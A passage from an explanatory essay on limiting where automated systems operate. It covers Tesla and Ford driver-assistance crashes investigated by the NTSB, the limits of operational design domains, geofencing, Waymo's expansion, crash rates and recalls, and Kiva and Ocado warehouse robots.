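The NTSB said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to verify that they had. "System safeguards were lacking," the NTSB's chairman said, according to Fortune (2017). Tesla replied that Autopilot significantly increases safety and promised to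 evaluate the recommendations.

After the crash, Tesla made the timing of its hands-off warnings depend partly on road type, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

In March 2019 a very similar crash killed a Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that 34 side roads and driveways joined the highway within five miles, so the highway was outside the conditions in the manual. The Tesla driver had switched on automatic steering only about ten seconds before the car hit a lorry that had pulled out across its path. At the car's speed of 69 mph, the first hands-off warning would have come after about 25 seconds.

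Tesla had told the NTSB that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. That seems inconsistent with J3016, whose definition covers any driving automation system. Tesla also argued that Autopilot is safe on many kinds of road as long as the driver pays attention. This may be true, but it depends on the driver's attention, which failed in both crashes. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and the car could already identify what kind of road it was on.

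By January 2020 the other five manufacturers had given the NTSB responses it considered acceptable, but Tesla had not formally replied. NHTSA had said that it did not plan to develop a verification method but would act if it found a safety defect. In 2021 it opened an investigation that led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update. The update added alerts and extra checks for drivers who use automatic steering away from controlled-access highways.

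### Crashes on permitted roads

Ford took the other approach with BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. The software allows hands-free driving only on designated roads, so the boundary doesn't depend on whether drivers have read the manual. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls this geofence a beneficial safety measure. It also describes two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people on roads inside the geofence.

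In San Antonio, at about ten at night, a Ford going 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver had looked at the road for one second and at the car's touchscreen for four. In Philadelphia, at about three in the morning, another Ford, whose driver had been drinking, hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Neither Ford braked. Just before each crash, another driver had swerved around the stopped vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier.

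The NTSB concluded that a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness together were probably more than the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle. The geofence excluded none of these. It also let the car into the work zone, because the bends and lane widths there were still within the limits Ford had set. Excluding unsuitable roads can prevent a crash like the one in Williston, but it does nothing about a stopped car on a suitable road. (A stopped car in a live lane is also what Autopilot's response to an incapacitated driver could produce.)

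The NTSB recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also wanted tighter control of speed, since drivers could set the cruise control's automatic speed limiting to allow 20 mph over the limit, or leave it off. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, and NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to the reporter David Shepardson. A recent federal standard for emergency braking covers the combination of circumstances in these crashes. But in 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned proposal to make cars record more data about partial automation, which would have helped investigators learn how often such systems fail.

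### A mattress, a police officer and a bad combination

Suppose a mattress falls off a van onto one of the shuttle's permitted roads, and the table doesn't list mattresses. Under a permissive definition the shuttle is still inside its ODD and must deal with the mattress, while under a restrictive one it is outside and must stop. Stopping is easier than steering around the mattress, so the restrictive definition helps. But the shuttle has to detect the mattress either way, and the restrictive definition doesn't make that easier.

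The designers could add a row to the operational design domain that says "no debris". This would make clear what they had designed for, but it wouldn't stop vans from dropping things.

The difficulty is partly that an ODD lists attributes, and a falling mattress is an event. In ISO's terms, an ODD describes the conditions in which a vehicle operates, and a test scenario adds what happens in them, including triggers and the behaviour of other people. An ODD that permits pedestrians therefore covers someone waiting at the kerb, someone who faints in the road and a child chasing a ball. An ODD can sometimes exclude an event by excluding its cause. For example, banning vans prevents most falling mattresses, but the only way to exclude pedestrians who faint is to exclude all pedestrians.

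A police officer directing traffic raises a different problem. Hawkins cites a list of ODD factors by Koopman and Fratrik that includes police traffic stops as an example of something rare but within scope. An ODD author who has thought of police officers can choose whether to include them. Excluding them is awkward because an officer usually turns up after something else has gone wrong, and no map shows where that will be. The shuttle also has to distinguish an officer from other pedestrians to detect that it has left its ODD, and if it then stops, it may block the road that the officer is trying to clear. Including officers means that the shuttle has to interpret their gestures, which is the sort of open-ended task that an ODD is supposed to avoid.

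Combinations of conditions are harder still. The shuttle's ODD permits daylight and roads wet from light rain, but late on a winter afternoon, low sun on wet tarmac could dazzle the cameras and hide the lane markings. Nothing would trigger a stop, because each condition satisfies its own row of the table.

Shakeri's notation can express a rule against this, because it lets an author negate any combination of statements, such as "not (low sun and wet road)". But it is hard to know which rules to write, because ten attributes with three values each produce 59,049 complete combinations. Engineers could plausibly examine all 405 pairs of values, but there are 3,240 triples, and the BlueCruise crashes involved a triple.

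### Putting probabilities on the conditions

Most of those combinations will hardly ever occur, and an ordinary ODD doesn't show which ones will. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes dividing the ODD into classes of situation and giving each class a probability of occurring. This is similar to Musa's operational profile, but the classes describe a vehicle's surroundings rather than the tasks users give a program.

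Wiesbrock uses software that tells cats from dogs to show why the probabilities matter. The software correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer should expect an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could get the German figure by reweighting the results to match that ratio. Engineers could reuse old driving tests in the same way if they know which class each test belongs to.

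Writing down a probability for each of 59,049 combinations would be impractical. The modeller instead states how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Dependence can greatly change how often conditions coincide. Suppose that heavy rain and strong wind each occur in 5% of hours. If they were independent, they would coincide in 0.25% of hours, but if half of the hours with heavy rain also have strong wind, they coincide in 2.5%, ten times as often. Testers who assumed independence would then test that combination far too little.

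Testers can also use the model to decide when to stop. Suppose a system must fail no more than once in 1,000 situations, and its true failure rate is half that. With a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good system and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad one, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 31,500 randomly drawn tests. The rule of three requires only 3,000 but allows no failures. This system would fail at least once in 3,000 tests about 78% of the time, even though it meets the requirement.

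An average failure rate can hide a group of cases in which the system fails too often. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to overlook a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It overlooks light-skinned people far less often than that and dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate, so the average is about right although the system is unacceptable. The remedy is to hold one attribute constant and test that part of the ODD separately. Engineers could do the same for rare situations that random tests would probably miss, such as a police officer in the road.

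All of this requires a complete list of classes. Wiesbrock wants modellers to keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a given class, but he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. He argues that a rough model is still better than none, which seems right for conditions that somebody has listed. But if nobody has listed mattresses, the model assigns them no probability, and testers never sample a case that includes one.

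## Geofencing and the robotaxi record

Location is one of the easiest conditions in an ODD to check. A shuttle may have trouble measuring fog or recognising a police officer, but satellite positioning is enough to establish that it is two kilometres outside the business park. Geofencing software usually stores the boundary as a list of corner points and repeatedly checks whether the machine's position is inside it. One common test draws a line from that position to the edge of the map. The machine is inside if the line crosses the boundary an odd number of times.

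The software also has to start braking the drone well before it reaches the line. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and takes three seconds to stop covers about 22 metres while braking, and its satellite position may be several metres out.

### Blocked zones, warnings and service areas

Geofences differ in what happens at the boundary. A hard stop prevents the machine from crossing, whatever its operator wants. A warning alerts the operator, who decides whether to cross. A service boundary determines which trips a company accepts, so a passenger can't book a robotaxi to an address outside it.

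The drone maker DJI has used both hard stops and warnings. It introduced geofencing in 2013. A DJI drone compared its position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through an app and would not enter the zones (Fortune, 2015). The zones included airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House, and DJI added temporary ones for emergencies such as wildfires (Videomaker, *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*).

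In January 2025 the company removed these hard stops from most of its drones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show Federal Aviation Administration data instead of its own, and that the old no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots can bypass the new warning (The Droning Company, *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, 2025).

DJI defended the change by calling the system a tool for education rather than enforcement. It had adopted the system voluntarily when there were few formal rules for drones. A hard stop can also block people with a good reason to fly in a zone, such as a fire crew. But a warning, like the advice in Tesla's manual about where to use Autopilot, works only if the operator heeds it. Around the time of the change, an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft. One collision isn't enough to establish which system is safer, but hard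 stops are meant to prevent accidents like this.

Driverless cars in California now have to obey a kind of hard stop too. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can declare a temporary "do not enter" zone, and cars already inside must leave. Here a public authority draws the boundary at short notice, and the company has to send it to every car.

### What a boundary on a map can exclude

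A geofence can exclude situations by location, such as unmapped roads, towns whose traffic rules the developers haven't studied and, to some extent, whole climates. A robotaxi confined to Phoenix will hardly ever drive in snow. The boundary cuts the share of such encounters almost to zero, and leakage is low because position is easy to measure.

Cars kept in one area also drive the same streets repeatedly. If one junction has a badly placed traffic light, a fleet that passes it hundreds of times a day will soon give the engineers plenty of examples, while cars spread thinly across a country might pass it once a month.

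Restricting robotaxis to mapped streets doesn't prevent hazards on those streets, such as cyclists falling off, water mains bursting or lorries shedding their loads. A power cut like the one in Koopman's example can affect a whole service area at once. A company could avoid streets that have schools or tend to flood, but each exclusion makes the service less useful, and a road crew can close a lane almost anywhere.

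### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest public record of operating within a service boundary. In 2018 it could test only in parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns in California. Its executives planned to start in "a limited territory" and expand as they gained confidence and experience, according to Automotive Fleet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November 2026 the company ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

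The steps are easiest to follow in a single city, such as San Diego.

- In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged Waymo's permitted area, which had mainly covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the new area took in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border.
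- In July 2026 Waymo prepared to take human supervisors out of its San Diego cars, as Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported.
- In August the CPUC (2026), the state commission that decides whether driverless services may charge fares, approved a filing that Waymo had made in January.
- In September the company began admitting people who had signed up in advance, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
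- On 14 October, in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company opened the service to anyone with its app.
- Two weeks later San Diego was one of five areas that together gained nearly 250 square miles of coverage, as Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported.

San Diego was therefore inside the permitted area for most of a year before the public could ride there. A robotaxi company can have permission to drive in a much larger area than it uses.

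Waymo expanded the types of road it used separately from its service areas. In 2025 it began offering the public driverless rides on freeways (motorways) around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and it later added Miami and Austin. In the other ten metropolitan areas, its passenger rides still avoided freeways.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company extends the range of weather its cars can drive in. By then the cars could operate in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and the company was working on snow. Engineers first sorted snow into conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice, and collected data from tens of thousands of miles of driving in places such as upstate New York. They then taught the same driving system that Waymo uses everywhere to handle these conditions, for example by telling slush from ice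 and slowing down when the tyres lose grip.

For validation, the company drives on public roads, tests cars on closed courses, where it can make them skid on ice, and simulates rare events such as a snowfall in New Orleans. Finally, it opens the service with rules about when cars may operate in local conditions. So once the cars can handle snow, the weather limit moves from "no snow" to some amount or kind of snow.

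*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a similar sequence of closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads for new cities. Waymo (2026) adds that the system undergoes a formal safety review before deployment and that the company has published the acceptance criteria.

### Crash rates inside the boundary

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles with no human driver, and the company estimated that they had prevented 841 crashes with injuries. The detailed figures on Waymo's safety page, which go up to March, cover 220.6 million miles in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

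| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82% to 99% |

The intervals in the last column follow from the published rates and reductions, taking the human rate as exact. The bottom one is wide because it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 50 at the human rate. (Waymo plots its own intervals, which also allow for uncertainty in the human rate.)

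The comparison counts all crashes, regardless of fault. Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human data come from police records in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo's analysts assume that 32% of human injury crashes are missing and adjust the benchmark upward. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

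The size of the benefit depends on the type of crash. Collisions between vehicles at intersections injured someone 13 times, compared with 340 expected at the human rate. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 73 compared with 139 expected, probably because careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles also found the intersection reduction. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* gives a 95% interval of 87% to 99% for that reduction.

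An independent study also found fewer crashes, but its results were less favorable to Waymo. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough that police would normally record them, and found 64 involving driverless Waymos. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers in the same four cities. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. The Austin sample was presumably small because Waymo was new there, and the company's later figures show 79% fewer injury crashes in that city.

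These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets where the company operates. They don't cover all driving, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and the cities in the data have no significant snow. Waymo also hasn't been able to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. A crash count also omits dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

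### School buses and flooded roads

School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so they are hardly a rare situation. Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a fault in how its cars behaved near school buses to a software release of August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, but not where the cars could drive. The software then sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

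The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered assurances about its updates, though the company was still installing the fix at that point. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district asked the company to stop operating when children were being picked up or dropped off, which would have been a geofence limited to certain hours.

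In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove past it, because a remote worker had wrongly answered "No" to the car's prompt about whether the bus's signals were active. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the robotaxi did no worse than the traffic around it. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix.

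Waymo handled floods differently, at first by shrinking the ODD. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water, and the car slowed but kept going until the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All 3,791 cars got the new limits at once, while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

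The company could impose the restriction quickly because the cars didn't have to judge the depth of water, which is difficult. It only needed to know where roads tend to flood and when heavy rain was coming. But passengers can't ride on those roads in heavy rain, including the many times when the roads don't flood.

### Closed lanes on open freeways

The freeway failures were more persistent. A geofence could in principle exclude a construction zone, but the zone may exist for only one night, and its edge is often marked by a row of cones.

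NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of its cars entering freeway construction zones. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix, five of them on one day, drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

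The failures came in groups, perhaps because every car runs the same software. If one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, others are likely to misread it too until someone intervenes, whereas after one human driver's mistake, the next may still read the cones correctly.

In June Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June and that passengers were returning to freeways in late July.

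The repair lasted a little over four months. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's DMV barred the company from all state freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets, where the order didn't apply.

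Two more recalls followed in late November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final fix, so for the moment it kept the cars off freeways. The other recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Whoever wrote the shuttle's ODD faced the same difficulty.

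### Scaffolding or a lasting condition

If Waymo's geofence has been scaffolding, a temporary support that its cars can eventually do without, the cars should do about as well in newer places as in older ones, and restrictions should stay lifted once the company has lifted them.

The data fit the first prediction fairly well. Atlanta has the fewest miles, 5.4 million, of the five areas in Waymo's figures. Waymo's cars had about five injury crashes there, compared with about 35 expected at the human rate. That 86% reduction, with an interval of roughly 67% to 95%, is in line with the other cities.

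Expansion hasn't obviously made the cars more dangerous over time either. An older calculation on Waymo's safety page gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By 220.6 million miles the total was about 66, so the rate over the additional miles was about 0.21 per million. The human rates used for comparison were nearly the same both times. The mix of cities changed in between, and the counting rules may have changed too, but the crash rate probably wouldn't have halved if Waymo were expanding faster than its cars' abilities allowed.

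But Waymo chooses where to expand and tests each place first, so good results in new cities could mean either that the cars have learned to drive in general or that the company is good at picking places they can already handle. Nobody has published crash rates for driverless Waymos in places the company considered unready, and collecting them would be reckless.

The second prediction fails for freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November, the last time after a software repair intended to solve the problem. Before freeway driving resumes, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timetable. The first remedy for floods was also to tighten the limits on where the cars could go, rather than to improve how they drove.

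The boundary of the service area looks like a temporary safeguard, since Waymo has kept expanding it with no visible rise in injuries. The need to be able to suspend driving on a type of road, or in a kind of weather, at short notice seems more lasting. Waymo can do this because it owns every car. It applied its flood restriction to the whole fleet within a day, whereas Tesla's customers could still use Autopilot on unsuitable roads years after the crash near Williston.

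But closing a road after a failure doesn't prevent the first failure, so it prevents serious harm only if the early failures are mild. They were mild in 2026, when the car in the San Antonio flood was empty and the cars that drove into the construction zones on Route 101 hit nobody.

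## Warehouses built around robots

A warehouse owner can choose the floor, shelves and lighting, decide who may walk where, and then buy robots that suit those conditions. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can choose which streets its cars use but has little control over what happens on them.

The best-known example came from Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company founded in 2003. Warehouses had used driverless vehicles since the 1950s, mostly to haul heavy loads such as engine blocks. Kiva instead used large fleets of small, cheap robots to carry shelves of ordinary goods. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) write in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* that the controlled, known environment greatly simplified the system's design and made it practical.

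### Bringing the shelves to the people

In a conventional warehouse, pickers (the workers who collect items for orders) go to the shelves. In a Kiva warehouse, they stay at stations around the edge of the floor, and robots bring the shelves to them. Each shelving unit, or pod, is about three feet square and has products on all four sides. The pods stand on a grid in the middle of the floor, and the robots are low enough to drive underneath them.

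An order passes through the system in five steps.

1. A central program receives the order and assigns it to a station, preferably one that is already working on orders for some of the same products.
2. The program chooses which pods to fetch and which robots to send, based on the distance and on how many of the needed products each pod holds.
3. The robot drives under the pod, lifts it a few inches, carries it to the station and turns it so that the right side faces the picker.
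4. Lights and a laser pointer show the picker which bin to take the item from and which box to put it in. The picker scans the item and packs it.
5. The robot takes the pod to any free space. Pods with popular products stay near the stations, and slow sellers go to the back.

Each station has a short queue of pods, so the picker gets a new one about every six seconds, which allows 600 picks an hour. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day, with two products in each. They estimate that 25 stations and about 200 robots could do this with about 25 workers, compared with about 75 in a warehouse with older automation.

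### What the robots don't have to do

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to work out where it is, a problem called localisation. Kiva engineers made this easy by putting printed codes on the floor. Robohub's *Meet the drone that already delivers your packages* (2016), a teardown of an old Kiva robot, describes a downward-facing camera that reads a code every 40 inches (about a metre).

Suppose a robot measures distance by counting turns of its wheels, with an error of 1%. After 500 metres without any codes, it could be five metres from its estimated position. With a code every metre, the error reaches about a centimetre before the next code corrects it. The codes also keep working when people rearrange the things around them, unlike the stored pictures that Polly used to recognise places.

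The robots mostly don't need to recognize obstacles because people stay off the robot floor. Anything in a robot's path is then another robot, a pod, or something that shouldn't be there. The central software tracks the robots and pods. To detect anything else, the robot in the teardown had infrared sensors and an air-filled bumper that stopped it as soon as the pressure changed, without identifying what it had touched. A robotaxi can't rely on contact in this way because it has to detect people before it hits them.

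The hardest problem Kiva avoided is manipulation. A large online bookseller may stock hundreds of thousands of different products, and other shops sell items that are soft, slippery or fragile. The Kiva robot lifts only pods, which all have the same kind of underside. A second camera points up at the pod, presumably to check that the robot has the right one. A person at the station does all the grasping, and can also notice a torn cover or a leaking bottle.

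With those problems out of the way, the software that finds routes can be simple. The robots use a standard version of A*, an algorithm from 1968 that appears in most AI textbooks. The grid is a network of squares, and A* gives each square n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the length of the route from the start to the square, and h is an estimate of the length remaining to the goal. On a grid, h can be the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. The algorithm keeps extending the route with the lowest score. If h never overestimates the remaining length, the first route to reach the goal is the shortest.

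If the goal is five columns and two rows away, for example, the starting score is 7. A step toward the goal adds one to g and takes one from h, so the score stays at 7, while a step away from it raises the score to 9. On an open floor, the search therefore spends little time on squares that lead away from the goal. Designers can also add a penalty to some squares to steer robots away from them.

A harder problem is deciding which robot should fetch which pod for which station. A warehouse may have tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of bins, and new orders keep arriving. In Wurman and colleagues' system, the software makes each decision as it comes up, using rules of thumb that estimate the cost to the warehouse owner. It doesn't try to calculate the best overall plan, because pickers work at varying speeds and the plan would soon be out of date.

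### The pilots and the Staples warehouse

Kiva ran two three-month pilots in 2005. One was in a warehouse that sent sample sweets to salespeople. The picker there had previously collected the sweets by forklift, and completed five to six times as many orders with the robots. By the end of the pilot the robots were working in three rooms, and the warehouse manager didn't want to give them back.

The other pilot was at a distribution centre belonging to Staples, the office supply company. Staples then bought a permanent system for a warehouse in Pennsylvania. It began work in mid-2006 with five stations and 30 robots, and within three months Staples had more than quadrupled the system's size. It eventually had well over 150 robots, ran 24 hours a day and handled half of the building's output. Its pickers filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyors. In spring 2007,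 Staples opened a second site near Denver, where robots also carried the boxes.

All three authors had a stake in these results. Mick Mountz founded Kiva, Peter Wurman was on leave from his university to work there, and Raffaello D'Andrea was an engineering fellow at the company. They also reported only what their customers permitted. The figures measure how fast the pickers worked, not how often robots failed or how many people it took to look after them. Staples's decision to buy more robots is probably better evidence, because Staples had seen the system run and was spending its own money. Amazon went further and bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million.

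At one customer's warehouse, an electrician needed to drive a cherry picker, a vehicle with a raised work platform, onto the robot floor to reach the rafters. The system's designers hadn't planned for this, but staff used Kiva's software to close a large area around the vehicle. The robots took other routes, and the workers picking orders kept receiving shelves.

A person anticipated the problem and drew a temporary keep-out zone, so the robots never had to recognise a cherry picker. California officials can now do much the same for driverless cars. For a route planner like A*, closing an area only requires removing some squares from the network. This works well when somebody knows about the exception in advance, as the electrician's colleagues did, but nobody knows in advance when an item will fall off a shelf.

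### Planning to recover quickly

A warehouse prevents most unexpected events, but its machines still break. Ocado, a British online grocer with highly automated warehouses, chose to respond quickly to breakdowns rather than try to plan for every one beforehand. Sykes and Keighren (2018), who both worked for Ocado's technology company, explain why in *Industrial-Scale Environments With Bounded Uncertainty*.

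The uncertainty in these warehouses is bounded, they argue, because nearly all of it comes from sources that the engineers already know about:

- wear and tear
- manufacturing defects
- dirt and contamination
- differences between machines of the same type
- the limits of what the hardware can do
- variation in radio communication
- variation in how people work
- human error

Sykes and Keighren say that the list isn't exhaustive, and it is short partly because its entries are broad. "Human error" could cover hundreds of different mistakes, and an engineer might never finish listing them separately.

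The control software can often recover from a problem without identifying its cause. If a container isn't where it should be, a worker may have moved it or a sensor may have failed, but either way the fix is often to scan the barcodes on the affected containers to find out which is which. Many causes lead to a few kinds of effect, such as a late container, a stopped machine or a container in the wrong place. The software needs a response to each kind of effect, so it can often deal with a cause that nobody has listed.

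Planning for failures in advance would take a lot of work. Sykes and Keighren give the example of 500 containers in motion at once, which requires at least 500 simultaneous actions. A plan with a separate response for each possible failure would need 500 responses, and another 124,750 to cover every pair of failures. Nearly all of this work would be wasted because most actions succeed.

The software plans as if the machines were reliable. Each type of machine has a performance envelope, the range of speeds and delays that engineers consider normal, so small variations don't disrupt the plan. When something goes wrong, the software works out which tasks are no longer possible, isolates the faulty machine and alerts an engineer if necessary. It also records the fault so that it can give less work to a machine that often fails. Then it makes a new plan for the affected tasks.

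Suppose one machine is carrying a container halfway along an aisle, where a second machine will take over. If the second machine breaks down on its way there, the software assigns the second half of the journey to a third. The third machine's later jobs may have to be rescheduled, but thousands of other machines carry on as before.

Data from a live Ocado warehouse suggest that most disruptions are this small. When the software had to replace part of its plan, it cancelled fewer than five tasks in over 95% of cases. In one example it cancelled 11 tasks at once, and the amount of work in progress dipped but recovered within about a second. It dipped in much the same way when 18 tasks happened to finish at almost the same time.

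A fault that invalidates the whole plan is more serious. In Sykes and Keighren's example, work stopped for just under a minute and took another 10 to 15 seconds to build up again. Such a stop takes less than 0.1% of a working day. Others could last longer, since workers sometimes have to repair or move a machine before the software can restart.

These results are from one company's warehouse, and they measure the size of disruptions, not their frequency. A warehouse with ten small faults a day and one with ten thousand could both meet the 95% figure. The data still support the main argument, because engineers would gain little by planning for a typical fault if it only interrupts work on a few tasks for a second.

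### Why one breakdown stays small

Quick recovery depends on having another machine that can do the same job. In the bookseller example, 200 robots serve 25 stations, or eight robots per station. If each station had its own eight, one breakdown would cut that station's deliveries by an eighth. Because any robot can carry any pod to any station, the software can spread the loss across the whole fleet, which shrinks by only 0.5%. A conveyor has no such spare capacity, so when one section jams, everything that depends on it has to wait.

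Restrictions reduce the number of failures, and having interchangeable robots makes each failure less disruptive. Interchangeability helps less with faults that affect all the machines at once, such as a radio outage or a faulty software update.

Stopping is also usually safer in a warehouse than on a motorway. A robot that stops while carrying a shelf through a fenced-off area mostly causes a delay. Sykes and Keighren contrast their warehouses with the surface of Mars, where a failure can be so serious that elaborate planning is worth the expense.

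Driverless metros have much of the Kiva floor's structure but less of its spare capacity. Rails steer the trains, and tunnels, fences or raised track keep out almost everything except other trains, whose positions the signalling system monitors. Many lines also have platform doors that open only when a train is in the station, so passengers can't fall onto the track. The Lille metro has had such doors and no drivers since 1983. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened a few years later, has no platform doors and relies on sensors that stop the trains if someone gets onto the track. In both systems the software mainly has to decide when to start, how fast to go and when to stop. But trains can't easily pass each other, so a broken-down train may hold up the whole line, with its passengers stuck inside until staff can reach them.

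### People on the robot floor

Keeping people away from robots works until something falls off a shelf. The robot can't pick it up because its designers deliberately left all grasping to people, who are on the other side of a fence.

Somebody therefore has to go into the robots' area, and *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes a worker who did this at an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut. Amanda Taillon went through a chain-link fence to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams among robots that each weighed about half a ton. Her belt signalled the nearest robots to stop and the others to slow down or change their routes. This created a keep-out zone that moved with her, so the robots still didn't need to recognise a person. Taillon said the work was "a little nerve-racking at first" because she could hear robots that she couldn't see.

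A single fallen item can also affect a much larger area than the square it lands on. BTW Media describes a 2019 Massachusetts Institute of Technology project with Amazon Robotics that studied fallen products, spills, broken-down robots and dirty floor codes. Workers might have to close off a large part of the floor before they could go in safely, which blocked useful lanes, worsened congestion and left pickers waiting. The project began because informal ways of handling these problems stopped working as the fleets grew. The researchers disguised the actual rates, so the study doesn't establish how common the problems were.

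The dirty codes are an example of the upkeep Kirsh describes. A floor marker removes the localisation problem only while the camera can read it, and robots, dust and spilled shampoo all make the marker harder to read.

Breakdowns also affect equipment outside the robot floor. *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) describes a visit to one of the company's newer warehouses, where the tour started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that was down. That is only one anecdote, but Amazon doesn't expect such problems to go away. According to The Independent, the company says warehouse staff can retrain to repair and guide the robots.

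### Amazon's fleet today

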